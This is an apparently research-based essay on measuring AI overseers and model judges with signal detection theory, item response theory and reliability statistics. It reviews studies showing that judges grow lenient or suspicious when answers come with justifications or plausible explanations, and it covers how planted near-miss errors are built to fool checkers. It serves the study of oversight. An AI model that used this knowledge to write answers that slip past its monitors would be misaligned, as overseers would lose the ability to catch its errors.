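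AceMath-7B-RM's many false alarms came mostly from a readiness to reject, since its sensitivity was higher than A's or B's. The education experts were both lenient and less sensitive. With the same *d*′ and a threshold at the midpoint, they would have caught about 71% of the planted errors but would also have rejected 29% of correct output.

V4-Flash has the same false-alarm rate in both rows, so its threshold lies 1.48 standard deviations above the average correct answer in each. The threshold need not have moved, even though the rows look like a shift towards leniency. The midpoint from which *c* is measured moved, because mid-solution edits look no more wrong to this judge than sound work does. A higher *c* on harder flaws is therefore not evidence that an overseer has relaxed its standards.

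### Perfect records

A perfect hit rate breaks the formulas, because *z*(1) is infinite, and a false-alarm rate of zero does the same. The *log-linear correction* avoids this by adding half a case to each count:

*H* = (hits + 0.5) / (flawed answers + 1)

*F* = (false alarms + 0.5) / (correct answers + 1)

An overseer who catches 20 flaws out of 20 then has a corrected hit rate of 97.6%, and *z*(*H*) is 1.98. One who catches 200 out of 200 has a corrected hit rate of 99.8%, and *z*(*H*) is 2.81. The estimated sensitivity of a near-perfect overseer therefore depends partly on the length of the test.

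Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, measured the bias these corrections introduce by simulating 10,000 experiments for each of many combinations of sensitivity, threshold and test length. The log-linear correction's average estimate of *d*′ was always too low. A common alternative, which adjusts only rates of exactly 0 or 1, was generally worse, and its average estimate could be too high or too low. Both did badly when tests were short and observers had extreme thresholds. For an observer with a true *d*′ of 1 and a false-alarm rate of 95%, the alternative correction gave an average estimate of 0.56 after 100 trials.

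### Where the threshold should be

How suspicious an overseer should be depends on how common flaws are and how bad each kind of mistake is, not on the overseer's sensitivity. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* gives the example of a commuter who looks at the sky each morning and decides whether to cycle or drive. Driving on a dry day and cycling in the rain are both mistakes, but a commuter who minds getting soaked far more than wasting petrol should drive even when there is only a little cloud.

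To minimise the expected cost, an overseer should reject an answer when its apparent wrongness is at least β times as likely to come from a flawed answer as from a correct one, where

β = [(1 − *p*) / *p*] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

and *p* is the share of answers that are flawed. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, give a fuller version that also counts the value of right verdicts. When the two distributions have equal spread, the best criterion is *c* = ln β / *d*′. *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making*, which computes the best threshold for animals in an experiment, describes it geometrically. It lies where the two curves cross after each has been scaled by how often its category occurs and how well a right response to it pays.

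With half the answers flawed and equal costs, the best criterion is 0, which is A's. If only 5% are flawed and the costs remain equal, an overseer with a *d*′ of 2 should move to *c* = 1.47. It would then catch just 32% of the flaws and reject 0.7% of the correct answers. That looks like negligence, but catching more would cost more in false alarms than it saved. Equal costs are unusual, of course. If a miss costs 19 times as much as a false alarm, the best criterion returns to 0. B becomes the cheaper of the two overseers once a miss costs about 49 times as much, and B's threshold is exactly right at about 156 times. (Rare flaws may also affect how closely people look, which this calculation ignores.)

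Instructions can change how readily judges reject an answer without changing how well they detect flaws. Stanislaw and Todorov cite research in which different definitions of "reasonable doubt" changed jurors' willingness to convict but not their ability to tell guilty defendants from innocent ones. Model judges also respond to what they are told, though not always by the right amount. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six open-weight models whether German texts were written by people or by AI, and told them how common AI texts were. When the stated log-odds changed, an ideal judge would shift its own log-odds by the same amount. The models shifted too little before their developers trained them to be assistants, and most shifted too much afterwards.

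Changing the model itself can also shift the criterion. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, studied a different judgement: whether a situation calls for action. On one benchmark, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had similar balanced accuracies (0.65 and 0.64), but Gemma rarely used the available tool even when it should have, while Phi used it on most examples, including many where it should not have. Dong and colleagues nudged models towards acting by altering their internal activations, then trained four models to imitate their own nudged copies. The criterion moved with no significant change in sensitivity. Accuracy rose in models that had been too reluctant to act and fell in those that had been too ready. Training on correct labels both raised sensitivity and moved the criterion.

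When Dong and colleagues reversed their questions so that "No" meant "act", they found that most of the apparent caution in four of the 16 models tested this way was a bias toward answering "No". Anyone measuring a model overseer's criterion can run the same check by asking both "Is this answer correct?" and "Is this answer flawed?" about the same material.

### Confidence ratings and the ROC curve

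Researchers need more than one pair of rates to test the assumption that the two distributions have equal spread. They can get several pairs by collecting confidence ratings, because each boundary between ratings acts as a separate threshold. Suppose an overseer with a *d*′ of 2 sorts answers into "definitely flawed", "probably flawed", "probably correct" and "definitely correct", with boundaries at 2, 1 and 0 on the scale of apparent wrongness. The three boundaries give three pairs of rates from the same verdicts.

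| Ratings counted as a rejection | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| "Definitely flawed" only | 50% | 2% |
| Also "probably flawed" | 84% | 16% |
| Everything except "definitely correct" | 98% | 50% |

Plotting hit rate against false-alarm rate for every possible threshold gives the *receiver operating characteristic*, or *ROC curve*. A and B lie on practically the same curve. The area under it is 0.92. It would be 0.5 for an overseer who could not distinguish the two kinds of answer and 1 for one who distinguished them perfectly.

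If researchers plot *z*(*H*) against *z*(*F*) instead, normal distributions produce a straight line. Its slope is the standard deviation for correct answers divided by that for flawed answers, so equal spread gives a slope of 1. But in a test that mixes absurd answers with near-misses, the flawed answers will probably vary more than the correct ones. Suppose the flawed answers' standard deviation is 1.5 and their average is still 2. For the same overseer, the formula then gives a *d*′ of 2.00 with the threshold at 2, 1.67 with it at 1, and 1.33 with it at 0. A change in how readily the overseer rejects answers would therefore look like a change in skill. Researchers can guard against this by reporting the area under the curve and by analysing near-misses separately.

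Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, found unequal spread in three small language models that answered factual questions in 168,000 trials. Cacioli measured confidence as the probability each model assigned to its own answer. The slope was below 1 in all 42 conditions, and only 0.5 to 0.65 for the models trained to follow instructions. Because Cacioli treats correct answers as the signal, these slopes mean that confidence varied more across correct answers than across wrong ones. These models were rating their own answers, and overseers may show a different pattern, but it is not safe to assume equal spread.

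### Why choosing between two answers is easier

When an overseer sees one correct and one flawed answer and must pick the correct one, it needs no threshold. It can simply pick the answer that looks less wrong. The flawed answer looks worse by *d*′ on average. Each answer contributes its own random variation, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of √2. The probability of choosing correctly is therefore

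Φ(*d*′ / √2)

which is also the area under the ROC curve. At a *d*′ of 2 this comes to 92%. The best possible accuracy when judging answers singly, with half of them flawed, is Φ(*d*′/2), or 84%. A would improve from 84% to 92%, and B from 73% to 92%, because B's suspicion no longer matters. The advantage shrinks when flaws are hard to see. At a *d*′ of 0.5, it is 64% against 60%.

A score of 76% on a paired-answer test reflects the same sensitivity (*d*′ = 1) as 69% on a balanced single-answer test with an optimal threshold. Comparing the raw percentages would therefore favor the overseer who took the paired test.

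The formula assumes that the overseer doesn't favour either position, but some model judges strongly favour one. *FormalRewardBench* (2026), which tests how well models judge formal mathematical proofs, counts a comparison as correct only if the model picks the same proof in both orders. Gödel-Prover-SFT scored 36.4% when it rated proofs one at a time and 0.8% when it compared pairs. RISE-Judge scored 18.9% on single proofs and 32.0% on pairs.

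Other evidence on models is mixed. *MENLO* (2025), which covers how native-sounding AI replies are in 47 languages, found that model judges graded more accurately when given two replies side by side than when given one, even if the single reply came with three graded examples. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025), however, models that scored texts one at a time, with five examples to guide them, did at least as well as models that compared pairs. Both results concern matters of degree, where neither text has to be wrong, so they test the formula only loosely.

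Cacioli tried to check this directly by also giving the three models four-option questions. Sensitivity was far higher than in the confidence task, by 1.9 units on average. Scores near 100% explain part of the gap, since small differences in accuracy there produce large differences in *d*′. The wrong answers in the confidence task were also the model's own mistakes, which were plausible enough for it to give as answers, whereas those in the four-option task were distractors matched for topic and length. An overseer's score on ready-made distractors may therefore be a poor predictor of how it would handle errors it is prone to make itself.

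### Do detailed justifications make overseers gullible?

AI agents often give an answer along with an account of how they checked it. *Beyond Accuracy* tested whether such accounts lower model overseers' sensitivity or shift their criterion. The experiment used 19 tasks built from real Yelp reviews. In one, a user wants a French restaurant in Nashville that is cheap and has good food and service. The overseer sees four restaurants, seven review excerpts and an assistant's recommendation. The recommendation either meets every requirement or breaks exactly one. When it breaks one, at least one of the excerpts always shows the problem, in this case a complaint about an $80 meal for two.

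Each recommendation came with one of four levels of justification: none, a four-step summary, a longer version that went through the requirements one by one and declared each satisfied, or that longer version plus a claim to have re-examined one particular requirement. In flawed recommendations, that requirement was the one that had been broken. In half the trials, labels showed which restaurant each review described. Five models judged every combination three times, producing 4,551 usable verdicts. The table gives the combined results for the trials without labels.

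| Justification | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 80% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Four-step summary | 99% | 50% | 75% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Requirement by requirement | 100% | 60% | 70% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| With the extra claim of checking | 100% | 60% | 70% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

Hit rates stayed near 100%, and the extra false alarms came mostly from three models. Between no justification and the most elaborate one, the false-alarm rate rose from 58% to 96% for Qwen3-next-80b, from 53% to 75% for MiniMax-M2.5 and from 37% to 58% for Gemma-3-27b. It rose much less for Claude Opus 4.6, from 22% to 30%, and Claude Opus 4.7, from 26% to 37%. Length alone does not explain the pattern, because the longest justification led to no more false alarms than the slightly shorter one.

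About 60% of the reasons overseers gave for wrongly rejecting a recommendation were that they could not tell which restaurant a review was about. The labels eliminated that complaint and, with the most elaborate justification, cut Qwen's false-alarm rate from 96% to 65%. Even with labels, Qwen's false-alarm rate rose from 25% to 65% as the justification became more elaborate. Many of the remaining wrong rejections came from treating a requirement as broken because no review confirmed it. Qwen's confidence averaged 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected an answer and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one, so requiring higher confidence for a rejection would have helped very little.

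Among 1,000 recommendations, half of them flawed, the requirement-by-requirement justification would prevent about 7 misses and add about 105 false alarms. The extra suspicion is therefore worthwhile only if a miss is more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm.

The experiment is a weak test of near-misses, because each error broke a single, concrete requirement and the evidence against it was always visible. A justification might still keep overseers from noticing an error that takes work to uncover. The sample is also small, with only nineteen tasks from one domain, and repeating each judgment three times does not make it larger.

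The claim that sensitivity held steady is less well supported than the claim about false alarms. Qwen's published figures imply that, without labels, it caught all 57 flawed recommendations both with no justification and with the most elaborate one. After the log-linear correction, its *d*′ is about 2.2 with no justification and 0.7 with the most elaborate. The drop could be a large loss of sensitivity or an artifact of hit rates at the 100% ceiling. To keep a *d*′ of 2.2 with a false-alarm rate of 96%, Qwen would have needed a true hit rate above 99.99%, and 57 correct verdicts are too few to distinguish that from 99%.

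Pooling the five models does not solve the problem. Stanislaw and Todorov advise pooling only observers with similar sensitivity and bias, and these five differed widely in bias. Pooling the invented overseers A and B would give a *d*′ of 1.75, although each has about 2. The models' catches are better evidence that they still saw the errors. In 98% of catches, the model named the requirement that had actually been broken, and this share barely changed with the justification.

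### When explanations make overseers lenient

Explanations can also shift the criterion the other way, toward acceptance. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models a picture, a question and a proposed answer, sometimes with a plausible explanation supporting it. With no explanation, the models rejected 42.4% of wrong answers and 23.3% of correct ones. An ordinary explanation lowered those figures to 29.7% and 12.6%. With flaws as the signal, *c* rose by about 0.4 on average, and *d*′ did not clearly change. Overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed most of the effect. Arguments written to be persuasive did no more harm than ordinary explanations.

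The models in this experiment were much worse at seeing errors than those judging restaurants, which probably explains some of the difference. An overseer that can't reliably check a picture has more reason to rely on the words beside it. The difference may also depend on what the explanation refers to. When Cai and colleagues attached an explanation written for a different picture, all 14 models became more ready to reject, and false alarms rose by 30.7 percentage points. The restaurant overseers also rejected more when they could not connect the claims to the evidence.

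"No clear change in *d*′" is also weak evidence that sensitivity stayed the same. Because *d*′ is the difference between *z*(*H*) and *z*(*F*), while *c* is half their sum, random error is twice as large in *d*′ as in *c*. An experiment can therefore detect a shift in criterion but miss an equally large change in sensitivity. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) reports that model verifiers became more lenient after an earlier episode of auditing and repair in the same context. None of 15 comparisons showed a reliable change in *d*′, but the paper states that the test could not rule out a small one. The leniency was useful in this case, because about four in five of the verifiers' original false alarms cited errors that did not exist.

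### Scoring people who check AI work

Peh and colleagues propose a way to stop candidates from earning marks by distrusting everything when a job test asks them to check an AI's draft. The draft mixes unsupported statements with true but surprising ones. Correcting an unsupported statement counts as a hit, and changing a true one counts as a false alarm. To pass, a candidate must catch the errors and leave the correct content alone.

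The test needs surprising true statements because if they were all bland, even a very suspicious candidate would flag none of them, and the false-alarm rate would not show how ready the candidate is to reject. People are tempted to reject a surprising truth, much as they are tempted to accept a near-miss.

Suppose a hypothetical draft contains five errors and five surprising but true statements, and is scored with the log-linear correction. A candidate who changes all ten statements catches every error but has a *d*′ of 0. One who corrects four errors and wrongly changes one true statement gets 1.35. A flawless candidate gets 2.77, the highest estimate possible with only ten statements. Peh and colleagues therefore recommend estimating sensitivity across several tasks.

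An institute is developing the test commercially, and its staff have so far tried it only on simulated candidates. The trial did not establish whether the scoring penalises excessive suspicion, because the AI told to act as an over-checking candidate mostly behaved sensibly anyway. When the AI assistant received a draft together with its source, it corrected all the errors in all 15 runs. A candidate who can paste both into the assistant may therefore pass a test like this without checking anything.

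## Placing overseers and near-misses on one scale

An overseer's hit rate and *d*′ depend on the flaws in the test as well as on the overseer, so two overseers who took different tests are hard to compare. *Item response theory* addresses this by estimating each overseer's ability and each answer's difficulty together, from the same verdicts. Its simplest models use only whether each verdict was right, which works for exams, but they do not separate an overseer's skill from leniency.

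### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

The *Rasch model* gives each overseer an ability θ and each item a difficulty *b*. The *two-parameter model* adds a discrimination *a* for each item. The probability that overseer *j* judges item *i* correctly is

*P*(correct) = σ(*a*ᵢ(θⱼ − *b*ᵢ)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

The Rasch model is the two-parameter model with every *a* set to 1. The nominal response model reduces to the two-parameter model when there are only two options. Here are four invented items and two invented overseers.

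| Item | *a* | *b* | Overseer with θ = 0 is right | Overseer with θ = 2 is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious flaw | 1 | −2 | 88% | 98% |
| Near-miss | 1 | 1 | 27% | 73% |
| Near-miss that separates overseers sharply | 2 | 1 | 12% | 88% |
| Near-miss whose flaw is debatable | 0.3 | 1 | 43% | 57% |

An item's difficulty is the ability at which an overseer has an even chance of being right. All three near-misses have a difficulty of 1, halfway between the two overseers, but they differ in discrimination, which is how well they distinguish one overseer from the other. Discrimination should be close to 0 if specialists disagree about the answer. Negative discrimination means that more able overseers do worse, which suggests that the reference label is wrong.

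Under the Rasch model, an overseer whose ability is two logits higher than another's has e², or about 7.4, times the other's odds of being right on every item. When all overseers judge the same items, the model ranks them by their number of correct verdicts.

### Leniency that looks like ability

An overseer who is quick to reject gains on flawed items and loses on sound ones, so the estimated ability depends on the mix.

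Overseers A and B from the previous section both had a *d*′ of about 2, but B rejected answers much more readily. If 80% of the items are flawed, B is right 88% of the time and A 84%, so the Rasch model ranks B higher. If only 20% are flawed, B's accuracy falls to 58% while A's stays at 84%, and the ranking reverses. The two-parameter model does not solve this, because if overseers differ more in leniency than in skill, it may well fit leniency as the "ability", with positive discrimination for one kind of item and negative for the other.

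Samara (2026), in *Signal detection theory with multilevel models for dyadic judgments*, describes the same problem in speed-dating research. If 15% of partners are interested, women who are no more perceptive than men but less inclined to assume interest could judge it correctly 67.5% of the time, compared with 51.4% for men.

### Grading students' short answers

Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, fitted a Rasch model to correct and incorrect verdicts from 17 open-weight LLMs. The LLMs compared students' answers from two science datasets, SciEntsBank and Beetle, with a reference answer and labelled each one correct, partially correct, contradictory, irrelevant or outside the subject. A verdict counted as correct if it matched the experts' label. The fit also let each LLM do better or worse on particular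 questions. Cong and colleagues decided against the two-parameter model because it would have needed a separate discrimination parameter for every student answer.

Ability estimates were very stable. When the researchers split the student answers at random and fitted each half separately, the two sets of abilities correlated at 0.99 or higher. When they split the 17 models instead, the two sets of difficulties correlated at only 0.79.

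On the hardest fifth of SciEntsBank answers, Gemma-3-12B was right 16.6% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 2.1%, compared with 20% for labels chosen at random. These figures understate the models' ability because the same verdicts determined which answers counted as hardest. The type of error is more informative than the accuracy. Models often marked hard, partially correct answers as fully correct, which is this task's equivalent of accepting a near-miss. Hard answers tended to be further in meaning from the reference answer, though no feature correlated with difficulty much above 0.3, and length hardly mattered.

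The results also include an ability estimate that probably reflects bias. On Beetle, the smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, matched the experts on 41% of answers and Llama-3.1-8B on 39%, so Qwen received the higher ability estimate. A score that gives the five labels equal weight reverses the order, with 0.19 for Qwen and 0.34 for Llama. Qwen, which came last on SciEntsBank, most likely matched more answers on Beetle because it favoured a label that happened to be common.

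### Modelling rejections instead

The remedy is to make the rejection itself the outcome and include whether the answer is really flawed as a predictor. Samara's version, with "reject" in place of "interested", is

*P*(reject) = Φ(α + β*x*ᵢ + *u*ⱼ + *w*ⱼ*x*ᵢ + *v*ᵢ)

where *x*ᵢ is 1 for a flawed answer and 0 for a sound one. The average overseer rejects typical sound answers at a rate of Φ(α), and β is how much more readily that overseer rejects typical flawed ones. Overseer *j* differs from the average by *u*ⱼ in readiness to reject and by *w*ⱼ in response to real flaws. The last term, *v*ᵢ, covers whatever makes answer *i* look better or worse than others of its kind. An overseer's sensitivity and criterion follow directly:

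*d*′ⱼ = β + *w*ⱼ

*c*ⱼ = −(α + *u*ⱼ) − (β + *w*ⱼ)/2

With α = −1 and β = 2, the average overseer is A. B has the same sensitivity and a *u* of 1.05.

| Answer | *v* | A rejects | B rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical flawed answer | 0 | 84% | 98% |
| Near-miss | −1.5 | 31% | 71% |
| Typical sound answer | 0 | 16% | 52% |
| Sound but surprising answer | +1 | 50% | 85% |

Overseers and answers now share the scale of apparent wrongness. The near-miss averages β + *v* = 0.5, below A's threshold of 1 and above B's threshold of −0.05. In the model, B catches the near-miss more often because B's threshold is lower, not because B is more skilled.

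The separate term for each answer matters even when only comparing overseers. Pratte (2010) shows that, in tests of recognition memory, averaging over easy and hard items can make a symmetric ROC curve look asymmetric, which is a sign of the unequal spread described earlier. Fitting all overseers at once also reduces the problem of perfect records, because the model pulls extreme estimates from short tests towards the group average.

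Misinformation researchers already use models of this kind to study how people judge whether headlines are true. *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* separates discrimination ability from response bias, which a model of correct answers alone could not do. *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, a meta-analysis, takes the same approach.

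The formula assumes that a near-miss is equally deceptive to everyone, apart from differences in overall skill. An answer that fools physicians but not lawyers would violate that assumption.

### How many overseers and items

Researchers learn most about an overseer's ability from a verdict when the overseer has an even chance of being right. Even then, the standard error in the Rasch model is about 2/√*n* for an ability estimated from *n* items or a difficulty estimated from *n* overseers. With 16 overseers, the standard error of a near-miss's difficulty is therefore about 0.5 at best, and reducing it to 0.2 takes 100 overseers. An error of 0.5 is large enough to change the weaker overseer's chance of correctly judging the first near-miss above from 27% to 18% or 38%.

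Cong and colleagues got results consistent with this arithmetic when they simulated verdicts from their fitted model and tried to recover the difficulties they had put in. With 17 graders, the typical error was 0.50 on both datasets. The two-parameter model needs even more overseers, because it estimates a second number for each item from the same verdicts.

For models of rejection, Samara suggests 40 judges with ten verdicts each as a starting point for a researcher's own simulations. In Samara's example, where judges differed moderately, that design kept the standard error of the average threshold below 0.15. Samara warns against treating the design as a general rule, and it would reveal little about any one judge. If an overseer with A's rates judges 20 flawed and 20 sound answers, the standard error of their *d*′ is about 0.48. With 100 of each, it is about 0.21. If the question is about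 near-misses, only near-misses count towards the flawed answers.

### Do people and models find the same things hard?

Many overseers mark answers on a scale instead of accepting or rejecting them. Their severity then plays the role of the criterion. Correlation with human marks does not show how severe an overseer is, because taking a point off every mark leaves the correlation unchanged. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared 11 models that marked essays. In its main comparison, all the models' correlations with human scores were between 0.47 and 0.56, despite very large differences in severity. On four sets of essays that two trained people had also marked, the models' average marks varied 8 to 15 times as much as the two people's.

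The *many-facet Rasch model* gives severity its own term. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, applied it to 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles, each marked from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Eight people (three experts and five crowd workers) and 17 open-weight models supplied the marks. For rater *r*, summary *i* and quality *d*, the log of the odds of giving mark *k* + 1 rather than *k* is

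θᵢ − ρᵣ − δ_d − τₖ

Here θ is the quality of the summary rather than the ability of the overseer. The other terms are the rater's severity, the difficulty of earning high marks for that quality, and the difficulty of the step from *k* to *k* + 1.

The researchers fitted the model separately to the human and the AI marks. For each fit, they measured the average gap between actual and predicted marks, which they call *residual hardness*. It is large when raters' marks still scatter after the model has accounted for each rater's severity and the summary's overall quality.

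People and models agreed moderately about which summaries were good (a correlation of 0.37) but hardly at all about which judgements were hard (0.15). With only the three experts and the seven models with at least 7 billion parameters, the rank correlation rose to 0.69 for quality but was 0.09 for hardness. Some of the disagreement may be noise, because each human figure averages only eight marks, or three for the experts.

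Each of the four qualities covers 1,600 summaries, so noise is unlikely to explain the differences between them. Cong and colleagues called a judgement hard if its residual hardness was above the median for its group.

| Quality | Hard for people | Hard for models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 51% | 75% |
| Coherence | 57% | 35% |
| Relevance | 43% | 42% |
| Fluency | 49% | 49% |

Consistency means that the facts in the summary match the article, so judging it comes closest to spotting a near-miss. People may therefore be poor guides to which factual errors will be hard for a model overseer to catch. But residual hardness measures scatter, not error, so a judgement would count as easy if every model overlooked the same false claim and gave the score that its fit predicted. For this reason, Cong and colleagues describe residual hardness as a diagnostic of unstable judging, not a measure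 of difficulty in its own right.

### Rewording the instructions

A model overseer may also change its marks when someone rewords its instructions. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, tested this by treating four versions of a prompt as four test questions. One was the original, and the others contained typing errors, extra line breaks or a few synonyms. Seven models used them to mark summaries, dialogue, chatbot replies and images. In the *graded response model*, the probability that prompt version *p* gives text *j* a mark of at least *k* is

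σ(α_p(θⱼ − β_pk))

where θ is again the quality of the thing under judgement. Each version has its own discrimination α and its own thresholds β, but all four share the same θ. With only two possible marks, this becomes the two-parameter model.

Choi and colleagues draw two main statistics from the fit. The first measures how much the prompt versions differ in how tightly each mark groups items of similar quality, and they want it below 0.1. The second is *marginal reliability*:

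ρ = variance of estimated quality / (variance of estimated quality + average error variance)

Reliability should be above 0.7, and a second standard covers consistency under trivial rewording. No model met both standards on every criterion. On summaries, GPT-4o had a reliability of at least 0.90 for all four qualities and met the consistency standard on three. When Gemini 2.5 Flash scored images, the consistency statistic, which is higher when scores are less consistent, was 1.0 or more on every measure, so trivial rewording had a large effect.

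Image marking had the highest reliabilities in the study, between 0.80 and 0.96, but the models' marks on images had almost no correlation with human marks. A model can evidently be reliable in this sense while measuring something other than what people care about.

Choi and colleagues also read a low ρ as a sign that a model "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge", but their own results make that hard to accept. All seven models scored between 0.34 and 0.53 when they judged, on a two-point scale, whether replies in a dialogue were understandable. These models did well elsewhere, so it seems more likely that the replies were about equally understandable, or that the scale was too coarse to record the differences, than that none of the models could recognise an understandable sentence. For naturalness of dialogue, GPT-4o's reliability rose from 0.57 to 0.95 when the researchers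 replaced a three-point scale with a five-point one.

### When a reliability coefficient describes the test

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) gives a general reason for caution about reliability coefficients, which compare real differences among the things being measured with noise. When one overseer marks a set of answers, the answers are being measured and the overseer is a fixed part of the procedure. The coefficient therefore has no separate term for the overseer's mistakes.

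One common coefficient, *KR-20*, measures how consistently the parts of a test rank those who take it:

KR-20 = [*K* / (*K* − 1)] × [1 − Σ *p*ₖ(1 − *p*ₖ) / *s*²]

*K* is the number of points on a checklist, *p*ₖ is the share of answers that receive point *k*, and *s*² is the variance of the total scores. Suppose the checklist has ten points and half the answers receive each one, so the sum of *p*ₖ(1 − *p*ₖ) is 2.5. If the answers differ only by chance, *s*² is also 2.5 and KR-20 is 0, even if the overseer never errs. If some answers contain nearly every point and others almost none, *s*² might be 7.3, and KR-20 would be 0.73 for the same overseer.

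Zhu tested this on 210 constructed answers to 15 science questions. Each question had a checklist of ten claims, and each claim had a distractor, a sentence of similar length on the same sub-topic that asserted something else. Each answer included a random selection of the claims, and each omitted claim had a 65% chance of being replaced by its distractor. Zhu therefore knew which claims each answer contained. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged which claims were present, and 180 of its outputs were complete enough to use.

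KR-20 was 0.5223 on Haiku's verdicts and 0.5231 on the error-free ones, but the two values are this close partly by coincidence. Errors scattered at random would have lowered the coefficient to about 0.47, but Haiku's errors clustered within questions and answers, which raised it again. Clustered errors can therefore raise an overseer's measured reliability.

Simulations show how much depends on the test. Zhu varied the spread in quality among the simulated answers. At a spread of 0, every answer had a 50% chance of containing any given claim, and at 0.8 the chance ranged from 10% to 90% across answers.

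| Spread of the answers | KR-20 with no errors | KR-20 with 10% errors | KR-20 with 20% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.4 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.46 |

An overseer that errs on 10% of verdicts gets a coefficient of 0.45 on one test, and an overseer that errs on 20% gets 0.46 on another. At Haiku's measured error rate of 4.72%, changing only the test design moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68.

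Two related statistics look even more like accuracy. The *dependability index* is a ratio of squared distances from a pass mark. *Livingston–Lewis accuracy* estimates how often a pass or fail result would match the result from a much larger pool of checklist claims. Zhu calculated both with a pass mark of five claims.

| Statistic | Haiku's verdicts | Error-free verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Dependability index | 0.60 | 0.54 |
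| Livingston–Lewis accuracy | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Actual accuracy of pass-or-fail decisions | 0.93 | 1.00 |

Both borrowed statistics put Haiku ahead of a scorer that makes no mistakes.

The two error rates describe the overseer much better. Haiku accepted 10.4% of absent claims (95% interval 5.5% to 15.5%) and rejected 0.1% of present ones (0.0% to 0.3%). If an absent claim is treated as the flaw to detect, these rates give a *d*′ of about 4.3 and a criterion of about 0.9, so Haiku was sensitive but lenient. Five of the 130 checklist lines in use accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so a developer can start by rewriting those five.

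The 10.4% combines distractors with missing claims, so it is not a false-acceptance rate for near-misses. One answer about how a refrigerator works contained the distractor "Evaporation releases heat into the interior", which reverses the direction of heat flow. Haiku correctly refused credit for the claim that the distractor replaced, but it gave credit for mentioning an expansion valve when the answer mentioned only expansion.

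Zhu's error rates come from one model and an artificial task. Sound claims matched the checklist word for word, which made them easy to recognise. The 30 unusable outputs came from only three questions, and counting every verdict in those outputs as an error would raise the overall rate from 4.72% to 18.3%. These limitations don't affect the argument about the coefficients, which follows from their formulas.

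The argument also applies to Choi and colleagues' marginal reliability, ρ. Suppose a model's quality estimates have an average error variance of 0.3. If the estimates have a variance of 1, ρ is 0.77, but on a more uniform set of texts, where that variance is 0.3, ρ is 0.5. The model is equally precise in both cases. Zhu therefore objects to judging the model by whether its reliability falls below 0.7, but credits Choi and colleagues with varying the prompt, which does provide information about the overseer. Comparing models on the same texts avoids part of the problem, but clustered errors can still inflate a coefficient.

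When there are no reference labels, Zhu recommends rewording the instructions and measuring how much the scores change. Repeating the same prompt is not enough. In a pilot with 20 answers, the scores were identical both times, which would give a perfect coefficient even if the scores were bad. Using only a few rewordings gives an imprecise estimate. Zhu simulated 200 studies with three wordings each, for an overseer whose scores depended on the wording but were otherwise perfectly repeatable. The estimated effect of wording averaged 0.177, with a standard deviation of 0.183 between studies. Choi and colleagues' four prompt versions probably leave similar uncertainty, which may be why GPT-4o-mini's inconsistency across prompts was 0.04 for the relevance of summaries and 0.92 for their factual consistency.

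## How near-misses are made and how their labels are checked

To calculate an overseer's hit rate and false-alarm rate, someone must first decide which answers are flawed. Researchers get flawed answers in four main ways. They plant errors in sound answers, collect errors that models make unprompted, have people or models write wrong options, or keep errors that have already fooled someone. The overseer's score depends on which method they use and on any mistakes in the *reference labels*, the verdicts that researchers treat as true.

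### Planted and natural errors

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, built five datasets for testing overseers, and they made the flawed answers differently in each.

| Dataset | Source of the flawed answers | Who or what checked them |
|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA (95 mathematics and science questions) | GPT-4 planted an error in an expert's solution | The researchers |
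| GPQA Diamond Plus (191 graduate-level science questions) | GPT-4 drafted an argument for a wrong option, and specialists usually revised it | Specialists, most with PhDs |
| Python650 (648 programming problems) | GPT-4 planted a bug that it later failed to notice | Test cases and two programmers |
| Adversarial MedQA (319 medical exam questions) | GPT-4 answered questions chosen so that 80% of its answers were wrong | Two clinicians |
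| CELS (452 arguments about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban) | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 argued for both possible answers to each question | Two or three specialists per sentence |

When researchers plant an error in a solution, they know what is wrong and where, and the original solution serves as a matched correct answer. The results still need checking. TheoremQA had 187 questions with an expert's solution, but only 95 passed review. Some original solutions contained mistakes or too little detail to verify, and GPT-4, which was used to plant the errors, did not always introduce a reasonable one. In four of the 95, the altered solution contained a serious miscalculation but still reached the right answer.

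Planted errors may not resemble the ones models make, and making them subtle takes work. For GPQA Diamond Plus, Recchia and colleagues wanted flawed solutions that could fool a non-expert who had time to search the internet. GPT-4 wrote 198 drafts, and specialists changed 165 of them. The researchers also altered the answer options for 19 questions, most often because the specialists could not argue convincingly for any of the existing wrong options.

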